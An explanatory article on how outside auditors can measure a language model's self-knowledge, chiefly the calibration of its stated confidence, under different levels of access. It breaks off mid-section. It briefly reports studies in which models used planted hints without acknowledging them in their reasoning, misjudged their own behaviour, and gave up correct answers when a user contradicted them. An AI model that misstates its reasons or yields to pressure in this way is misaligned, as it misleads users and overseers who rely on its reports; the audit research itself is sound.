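# What Outside Auditors Can Learn About a Model's Self-Knowledge from Text Alone

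## What counts as a model's self-knowledge, and what does an auditor get to see?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about themselves as fluently as questions about chemistry or law. A user can ask a model how sure it is, whether it can finish a task, how it would behave in some situation, or why it replied as it did. A model has self-knowledge to the extent that such answers are true. Outside auditors test companies' models for risks and check what the companies claim about them. A model that described itself accurately would spare them much of the testing, but often they can only send prompts and read the replies.

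Suppose an auditor asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model replies "Canberra". Asked how sure it is, it replies "95%". Asked what it would do if a user insisted that the capital was Sydney, it replies that it would politely keep to Canberra. The auditor can check the first reply in an atlas. One correct answer is compatible with either 95% or 55% confidence, so to check the second, the auditor needs many answers to compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. The third reply is a prediction, which the auditor can test by opening a new conversation and insisting on Sydney. If the auditor also asked what made the model so sure, the reply would concern something inside the model, and it is unclear whether more replies could show if it was true.

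### From weights to words

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recombines them using the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training set and that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The intermediate results are the activations, and these differ for every text. From the activations of the last layer the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

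$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token.

Suppose that after the question about Australia only three tokens are possible, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with logits of 5, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are closer together, at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and near zero the top token's probability is almost 1. The auditor sees only the sampled word, "Canberra", and none of these numbers. An auditor who could read the probability directly would need one query, but an auditor with only text can estimate some of these numbers by repeating the question. In 100 fresh conversations at temperature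 1, the answer should be Canberra about 87 times, give or take three or four.

Interfaces that report probabilities usually give the logarithm (the log-probability, or logprob), which for Canberra is about −0.14. The reason is that the probability of a whole reply $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is a product,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and logarithms turn a long product of small numbers into a sum.

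The model generated the "95%" by the same process, which doesn't copy the 0.867 into the reply. The digits of "95%" are tokens with their own probabilities. Later steps of the computation can use activations from earlier ones, so the number may well reflect some internal trace of uncertainty. It may also just be the sort of number people give when they name a capital city, and the reply would look the same either way.

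### What each kind of auditor sees

With text-only access, an auditor sends prompts and reads sampled replies, but sees no probabilities or internals. Grey-box access adds limited information or tools, such as token probabilities, some activations, or a fine-tuning service, which further trains a copy of the model on the auditor's examples. White-box access lets the auditor modify the model and gives full access to its weights, activations and gradients (how a small change in each weight would change the output).

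| Stage | Text-only | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing | Nothing directly, though fine-tuning changes them | Reads and edits them |
| Activations | Nothing | Sometimes a selection | Reads and edits them |
| Logits | Nothing | Sometimes | All of them |
| Token probabilities | Estimates from repeated sampling | Often, at least for the likeliest tokens | All of them |
| Sampled reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |

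The weakest kind of access is usually called "black-box", meaning inputs and outputs only, but people use the term loosely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing. It classes sampling probabilities as grey-box access and fine-tuning as white-box, and acknowledges that grey-box access varies widely in degree. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, moves fine-tuning on custom data to grey-box and keeps only fine-tuning with a custom training objective as white-box. Its black-box list also includes several things that ordinary customers never get: the model's raw written reasoning, versions without training against harmful answers, snapshots from the middle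 of training, and the option to switch safety filters off.

Other writers define these access levels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, defines grey-box access as access to server logs, system prompts and records of an AI agent's actions, but not to the model's internals. It includes training data in white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes white-box access as typically excluding it. "Grey-box access" in an audit report could therefore mean log-probabilities or server logs, so the reader needs a list of what the auditors could see. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing what access the auditors had.

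What an auditor sees also depends on the company's public API (the channel through which outside software sends requests to a model). Only some APIs return token probabilities. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and APIs differ in how much of it they show. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation describes an API that returns the chain of thought in a separate field. According to the same documentation, setting the temperature in this mode has no effect and produces no error, so an auditor who tried the 100-conversation experiment there would be sampling at a temperature someone else had chosen.

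According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, the visible reasoning of Claude models is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. The newer models return no reasoning text by default, so an auditor has to turn the summaries on. Asking a model to include its reasoning in its reply may not help either, since Anthropic notes that several recent models might refuse.

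An auditor can sometimes also write the opening words of the model's reply, such as "I am not certain, because", and let the model continue. Developers call this prefilling, and it is a different test from asking a question. Anthropic's API reference describes the feature and adds that models without support for it return an error. Fine-tuning through public services has become scarcer. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

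### Four things a model might know about itself

Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition. Researchers also apply the term to language models, but they don't agree on what it covers. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found the term used for anything from stating a confidence level to revising a draft. For an auditor, it is more useful to sort a model's claims about itself by what could prove them wrong.

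*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Measuring it requires many questions and an answer key.

*Knowledge of its own limits* means the model can tell which tasks it can do and which questions it cannot answer. To test this, an auditor can ask the model whether it will succeed at a task and then set the task. The auditor can also ask a question that has no answer. Liu and colleagues describe a medical test, MetaMedQA, which mixes fictional concepts and malformed questions into a multiple-choice exam to see whether a model recognises that it cannot know.

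*Self-reports of behaviour* are claims about what the model does or would do, like the promise to keep to Canberra. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests such claims against "behavioral ground truth", which is what the model does when the situation is actually run. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem. The researchers then added a short misleading statement to the prompt, and GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. When the researchers showed each model the edit in a separate query and asked whether it would change the final answer, both answered no.

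This yardstick differs from model to model. A model that changes its answer under only 5% of edits can score 95% by always predicting "no change", with no insight into any particular case. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each model with a simple rule based only on the overall frequencies in that model's behaviour, and count only the improvement over that rule as skill. They also point out that a correct forecast doesn't show whether the model used information about its own internals, a hint in the question's wording, or general knowledge of what language models tend to do.

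An auditor cannot check a model's *reports of internal states* against its behaviour, and can only partly check its *reports of reasons*. If a model says that a certain sentence in the prompt decided its answer, the auditor can delete the sentence and see whether the answer changes. Behaviour can also expose a reason that the model leaves out. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in a prompt; the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. But behaviour cannot confirm that a stated reason describes the computation that took place, because different computations can produce the same replies to every prompt the auditor tries.

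For internal states there is no behavioural record to compare with at all. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out what a report of such a state would have to satisfy. It must be accurate. It must also be grounded, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate without being grounded, because it learned the sentence in training and looked at nothing. The influence of the state on the report must run inside the model, too, and not through text that the model has already written, or else the model is only reading its own output as anybody could. (Lindsey adds a fourth condition, that the model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it puts this into words, and grants that his experiments do not show this directly.)

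To test whether a model's self-report is grounded in its internal state, a researcher changes that state and checks whether the report changes too. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, was able to do this by inserting patterns into a model's activations. A text-only auditor can change activations only by changing the prompt, which also changes the visible text, so a correct report may be based entirely on that text. For this reason, Lindsey holds that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from confabulation (plausible invention).

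### Measuring confidence

A model's confidence can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Under the standard definition, given in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), a model is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are right. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Measuring either property requires a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. The score can be stated confidence, which the model gives in words or numbers, or token confidence, which is computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The two can disagree, so anyone reporting a calibration result has to say which one they used.

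The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups (bins) by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer $x^+$ has a higher confidence score $\hat{s}$ than a randomly chosen wrong one $x^-$:

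$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(\hat{s}(x^+) > \hat{s}(x^-)\bigr)$$

Ties count as half. A model whose confidence has nothing to do with correctness gets 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Take two models that each answer ten questions and get six right.

| | Says 90% | Says 60% | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 5 right | 3 of 5 right | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 5 of 5 right | 1 of 5 right | 0.25 | 0.92 |

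Model A is 30 points overconfident on half its answers, and its confidence matches its accuracy on the other half, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Model B is 10 points underconfident on half its answers and 40 points overconfident on the rest, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25. A higher ECE is worse, so B is the worse model by this measure.

AUROC compares the confidence of every right answer with that of every wrong one, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs for each model. Each tie counts as half. For A, the right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs, the lower in 6, and the same in 12, so the score is (6 + 6)/24 = 0.50. For B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 20 pairs and the same in 4, so the score is (20 + 2)/24, or about 0.92.

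B is more useful than A because a user can accept its "90%" answers and check its "60%" answers. An auditor who has seen B's record can also correct most of its miscalibration by reading "90%" as "nearly certain" and "60%" as "probably wrong". Relabelling doesn't help with A, because its answers are equally accurate at both confidence levels. A could reduce its ECE to zero by saying 60% every time, but a user still couldn't tell which answers to trust. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. B scores 0.165 and A scores 0.285, where lower is better.

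AUROC has the opposite limitation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten points to every confidence a model states would leave its AUROC unchanged. ECE also changes with the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify. A and B were equally accurate, but when models differ in accuracy, skill at the task gets mixed up with skill at judging one's own answers. To separate the two, psychologists divide a measure of discrimination (meta-d′) by a measure of task performance (d′). A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information that went into the answers.

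An outside auditor who wants calibration figures will probably have to collect them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration.

### Privileged access

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can access that fact through its own internal states and an outsider with the same text cannot. A correct self-report is evidence of such access only when outsiders with the same text do worse.

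*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger as a human example of privileged access. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face or your words. A text-only auditor is in the position of those other people. Self-reports that rest on privileged access would therefore be the most useful to the auditor, but they are also the hardest for the auditor to check.

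Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition, on which a model introspects whenever it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. In their case study, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its own temperature setting was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can then say correctly whether he has a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer. Song, Lederman and colleagues reserve "introspection" for a process that is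 more reliable than any a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less.

Song and colleagues then repeated the temperature test with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, at settings from 0 to 2, and asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. When a different model received the same prompt and sentence, it judged the temperature no better or worse than the model that had written the sentence, and neither beat chance. The experiment required control of the temperature setting and a second model to serve as the outsider, but no access to activations or weights. It covers one technical fact about models current in mid-2025, and other studies, on other kinds of self-report, have found that the model does better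 than the outsider.

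## How well can a model's confidence be measured from its text?

A calibration test requires a confidence score for each answer, and an auditor with text-only access has to get that score from the model's replies. The auditor can ask for a probability along with the answer, ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, interpret hedging words such as "probably", or repeat the question and count how often the replies agree.

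### Asking for a number

Getting a stated probability takes only a few extra lines in the prompt. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and asked for the probability that the chosen answer was correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. It also specified a fixed reply format so that a program could extract the letter and the number. If a model refused or its reply was unreadable, they scored it as a random answer with 25% confidence, because dropping those replies would have inflated the scores of models that refuse most often on hard questions.

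In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models for a probability for every option on multiple-choice tests. When the probabilities did not add up to 1, they divided each by the total. For example, if a model gave four options 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, its top choice would become 0.67. On an open question, an auditor can ask the model for its best few guesses and a probability for each, since naming the alternatives may lower an inflated probability.

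Averaging a model's stated confidence over repeated prompts may improve calibration only slightly. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models for several candidate answers with confidences, repeated this three times and averaged the results. Across five question sets, the average ECE (the gap between confidence and accuracy) fell from 0.277 to 0.276 for Llama, from 0.378 to 0.360 for Qwen, and from 0.439 to 0.417 for Ministral.

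### Reading hedging words

Models also express doubt in ordinary words, which users interpret even when no one asks for a percentage. To score these words, an auditor has to turn "probably" into a number, and people disagree about the number. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) collected hedged answers in seven languages and had ten annotators per language mark the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase seemed to convey. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. The researchers therefore represented each phrase as a probability distribution and scored new phrases by their similarity to the ones already marked.

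They then tested 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, hedges scored in this way were better calibrated than percentages, and agreement between samples was better calibrated than either. On open questions, the mid-sized models' hedges had an ECE of 0.49, too large an error to treat the words as probabilities.

### Asking the same question many times

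Sampling agreement measures confidence by how often a model gives the same answer, without relying on what it says about its confidence. The auditor asks the question in, say, 20 fresh conversations, at a temperature high enough for the replies to vary. The auditor then groups the replies by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions, but for free text a person or another model has to judge which replies are equivalent.

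Suppose the 20 replies fall into groups of 14, 4 and 2. The agreement is the share of the largest group, 14/20 = 0.70. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes all the groups into account. If $p_k$ is the share of replies in group $k$,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all 20 replies agreed, the entropy would be zero. If the six minority replies all differed from each other, agreement would stay at 0.70 but entropy would rise to about 1.15. Entropy isn't a probability, so it can rank answers from more to less certain, but the auditor would have to convert it before calculating an ECE.

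These scores are also imprecise. With 20 samples, an agreement score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.10, and halving that error takes more than 80 samples per question.

A more serious problem is that a model can be consistently wrong, and agreement measures only how much its answers vary. If a model had learned in training that Sydney is the capital of Australia, all 20 replies would be "Sydney". Agreement would be 1.00, entropy would be zero, and more samples would not reveal the error. Rewording the question helps if the error depends on a particular phrase. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) describes this method for models that read images, as well as a visual equivalent, adding slight noise to the picture. If the model gives the same wrong answer to every version of the question, the error can be detected only by comparing the answer with the answer key.

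Disagreement between other models can sometimes help measure a model's confidence. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two auxiliary models over a third model's written reasoning and counted the tokens where their predictions differed sharply. In the simplest version of their score, confidence starts at 95% and falls by nine percentage points for each such token, reaching 5% at ten. The count helped reduce the average expected calibration error (ECE) of DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence on maths problems from 32–40% to 14–16%. The method doesn't require the audited model's own probabilities, but it does require the model's full written reasoning, which several companies hide or summarise.

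### What current models' numbers are worth

Two early studies of stated confidence have compatible findings, though they are often cited for opposite verdicts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) for the finding that the stated confidence of post-trained models is sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, though ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that in this study calibration tended to improve with capability. For example, if a model is right 75% of the time, a stated confidence of 90% is too high but still closer to the truth than a token probability of 99%.

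Most of the figures for current models come from outside researchers, because companies have largely stopped publishing them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report as an earlier case in which a company did publish them.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on mental simulation of physical scenes, exact arithmetic, recall of single words from famous books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models search tools and a folder of invented financial documents, and asked 41 questions about them, three times each. The table shows his results for folders that held only the relevant documents, with the ECE worked out from his four confidence bands.

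| Study | Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.07 |
| | GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.07 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.09 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.34 |
| Sánchez | Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 0.05 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 0.16 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence score of 90 or more, with an average of 98.5, so its scores hardly helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Fable 5 used a wider range, and 95% of the answers it scored at 90 or more were right.

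With only 41 different questions, the standard error of GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy could be as large as six points, which is still well below the 16-point gap. But Sánchez's grading program marked some correct answers wrong, such as "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million". When he added the missing equivalents, 46 answers across the six models and both test conditions changed from wrong to right, so the gaps in his study are probably somewhat too large.

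In *ConfidenceBench*, five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 that someone would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. This is less bad than it sounds, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67% of the time and scored 0.191, slightly worse than the baseline. But a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy that said 67% every time would score 0.22, so Opus 4.1's stated confidence did carry information about which of its answers were right. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had an expected calibration error of 0.05.

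Models with similar average calibration errors can also differ at the highest confidence level, where users are most likely to rely on an answer. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 all had an average calibration error of 0.12 or 0.13 when filling gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008, while Gemini's was 0.12.

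The longest public record is the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The leaderboard uses root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. When the exam came out, models had errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10%. The best model has since reached 55% accuracy. Among models with a published calibration error, the ten most accurate have errors between 20 and 57 points.

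Much of that improvement could have happened without any gain in self-knowledge. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% has a calibration error of 80 points when it gets 10% of the questions right, and 35 points when it gets 55% right. The exam was also likely to make models look overconfident, because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. Mistakes in the answer key add to the effect, because some confident correct answers are marked wrong. According to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated this finding.

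### Confidence before and after reasoning

If a model reasons before it answers, an auditor can ask for its confidence either before or after the reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) treats the earlier figure as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and the later one as an estimate of whether the particular answer it reached is right.

A model that states its confidence after reasoning has more information to use than it did before, but it also has a fluent argument for its own answer in its context. According to *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), the stated confidence may reflect that fluency, or patterns from training, rather than a calibrated internal probability.

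Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether reasoning makes stated confidence less accurate. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning consistently led to more overconfidence on questions about climate and health. However, the models judged how confident experts were in scientific statements rather than how confident they were in their own answers.

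Michael and colleagues found the opposite with *LifeEval*, a test they built for the purpose. The test gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing anything else. The five reasoning models were better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the six chat models, although their guesses were almost equally good. But the two groups also differed in training, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

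A cleaner comparison uses one model at several settings. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low, standard and high reasoning effort and got Brier scores of 0.141, 0.117 and 0.121, which suggests that some reasoning helps. The ECE was 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076, which is within the variation between runs.

Telling models to reason has also had little effect when they already do. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), prompts to think step by step did no better than a basic prompt. Asking the models to critique their own reasoning improved calibration overall but made Claude more overconfident.

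The evidence on sampling agreement is more one-sided. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested image-reading models with and without reasoning, and reasoning made agreement better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. For one small Gemma model, reasoning reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on visual maths problems from 0.52 to 0.27.

### Round numbers

Models tend to state their confidence in round numbers. On *LifeEval*, 91% of the chat models' figures and 61% of the reasoning models' figures were round. Terranova and colleagues also saw a preference for multiples of five. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three small open reasoning models ten times per maths question in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

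Rounding by itself does little harm to calibration. On *LifeEval*, Claude Sonnet 4 gave round numbers 99% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them only half the time and had an ECE of 0.10. Similarly, in the forum post *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct values than Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated.

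Confidence numbers stop being useful when they no longer vary with the question. Claude Haiku 3's average confidence on *LifeEval* was 80% and barely changed as the questions got harder, so its overconfidence grew almost one for one with difficulty. Training can hide this problem. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration, which lowered its calibration error (ECE) but did not raise its AUROC, which measures discrimination. An auditor who reported only the ECE would have recorded an improvement, yet the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier maths test to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

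### Wording and language

The prompt can change both the confidence a model states and what that number means. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from a prediction market. Each model had to answer yes or no and then state its confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that was 90% sure of "no" should have written 10. GPT-5.2 wrote a number below 50 only once.

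Yet only 40% of the events happened and GPT-5.2 was right 65% of the time, which is possible only if it answered "no" at least 76 times. It seems to have rated its confidence in its own answer, whether that was "yes" or "no". Nel scored the numbers as the prompt defined them, got an ECE of 0.395, the worst of the five, and attributed it to extended reasoning. If the numbers are instead read as confidence in the model's own answers, they averaged 80%, 15 points above its accuracy, so the model was still overconfident, but much less so. An auditor can catch this kind of error by checking that each number is consistent with the answer next to it.

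Asking a model for its confidence can also change its answer. Li, Liu and colleagues note that asking for confidence alongside the reasoning may alter the reasoning and lower accuracy in maths. The auditor can ask in a separate step instead, but the model's confidence then depends on how the answer is presented. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

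A model may state high confidence in an answer and still change it when challenged. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stated higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, but was extremely prone to changing its answers when the user contradicted it.

Language also matters. Terranova and colleagues asked their models the same 1,000 questions in each of the seven languages. Calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French, and the link between language and calibration remained after they controlled for accuracy. They did not test large commercial models, where the gap could be smaller or larger. Language also affects how people interpret expressions of confidence. The Japanese annotators assigned lower confidence to strongly worded phrases than other annotators did, so an auditor who applied an English scale to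 Japanese replies would overestimate the confidence they convey.

### How far a result carries

Whether a model looks overconfident can depend on the questions it is asked. Michael and colleagues found that the models' confidence averaged 88% across all tests, while their accuracy was 79%. But most of the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, and overconfident on logic puzzles. On the hardest *LifeEval* questions, the models stated 34% confidence when the true probability was about 10%.

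Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones. An auditor could therefore find the same model overconfident or underconfident by picking harder or easier questions.

Individual models vary just as much from one test to another. In *ConfTuner*, the untrained Llama model had an ECE of 0.15 on one question set and 0.48 on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.07 on *ConfidenceBench* but a calibration error of 46 points on Humanity's Last Exam. These two tests use different formulas for calibration error, and the exam figure is for the model with reasoning switched on, but neither difference is likely to explain most of the gap.

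Results don't carry over reliably from one version to the next either. Using the same questions and prompt, ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.07 for Opus 4.6. They also found that ECE rose in Google's Flash line, from 0.19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.34 for the newer 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Within those limits, a text-only auditor can measure calibration. If the questions are fixed, the answer key is reliable and the prompt is published, another auditor with the same access can repeat the test and should get nearly the same figure. *ConfidenceBench* falls short of this in one respect, because its questions are private to keep them out of training data. The auditor can report, for example, that Opus 4.6, asked in this way on these 200 questions, was off by seven points on average. The 46 points on Humanity's Last Exam count against the much broader claim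 that Opus 4.6 knows how sure to be.

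## What do token probabilities and activations add to a measure of confidence?

An auditor who has log-probabilities can compute a confidence score from the answer itself, without asking the model for one. An auditor who has activations can train a classifier to predict errors from the model's internal computation. As of December 2026, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's public API offers activations for their strongest models, and log-probabilities have also become hard to get.

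### Token confidence and P(True)

If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, token confidence is the probability of that token. For longer answers the auditor has to combine several probabilities. Suppose "Canberra" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.95. Their product is 0.76. Products shrink as answers get longer, even if the model is no less certain, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the $n$ token probabilities:

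$$c_{\text{tok}} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

For "Canberra" this gives 0.87. The result no longer depends on length, but it isn't the probability of the answer, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be calibrated.

Both versions of token confidence score a string of characters, but the auditor wants to know how confident the model is in a claim. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" split the probability of one answer, so each can have low token confidence even if the model would never name another city. Sampling agreement avoids this problem by grouping replies by meaning.

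P(True) avoids it in another way. The auditor shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False":

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{“True”})}{p(\text{“True”}) + p(\text{“False”})}$$

If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.18, with the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.80. An auditor with text alone can ask the same question but gets back only "True" or "False".

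Kadavath and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, introduced P(True) in 2022 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their largest models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions, and judged a proposed answer more accurately after seeing several other answers they had sampled. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-4 report plotted token confidence against accuracy on part of a multiple-choice exam. The ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. This is probably because pretraining rewards a model for matching the actual probability of each possible next token, while post-training rewards replies that people prefer, and so concentrates probability on the favoured reply. Many later researchers therefore asked post-trained models to state their confidence instead.

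### What one log-probability saves

An auditor who estimates a probability $p$ from $n$ fresh conversations gets a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When a model's probability of giving an answer is 0.70, estimating it from 20 samples gives a standard error of 0.10. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes 2,100 samples. With log-probabilities, one query is enough.

The saving is larger for rare replies. If a model gives a certain reply once in 1,000 conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is $1 - 0.999^n$. To make that chance 95%, the auditor needs

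$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

conversations, and a single sighting would still say little about how rare the reply is. A log-probability of −6.9 gives the rate directly.

The auditor may not be able to read a log probability as low as −6.9, which is a probability of about 1 in 1,000. APIs list only the most likely tokens at each position (at most 20, or five on some newer models), so a token this rare can easily be missing. If the rare reply is a whole sentence, the auditor has to supply it and ask for its probability, which is called forced decoding. Anyone can do this with an open model on their own computer, but commercial chat APIs usually report probabilities only for text the model has just generated.

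### What hidden reasoning does to the saving

The arithmetic above assumes that the model answers straight away. If it writes a chain of reasoning $r$ first, the probability of an answer $y$ is an average over all the chains it might have written:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

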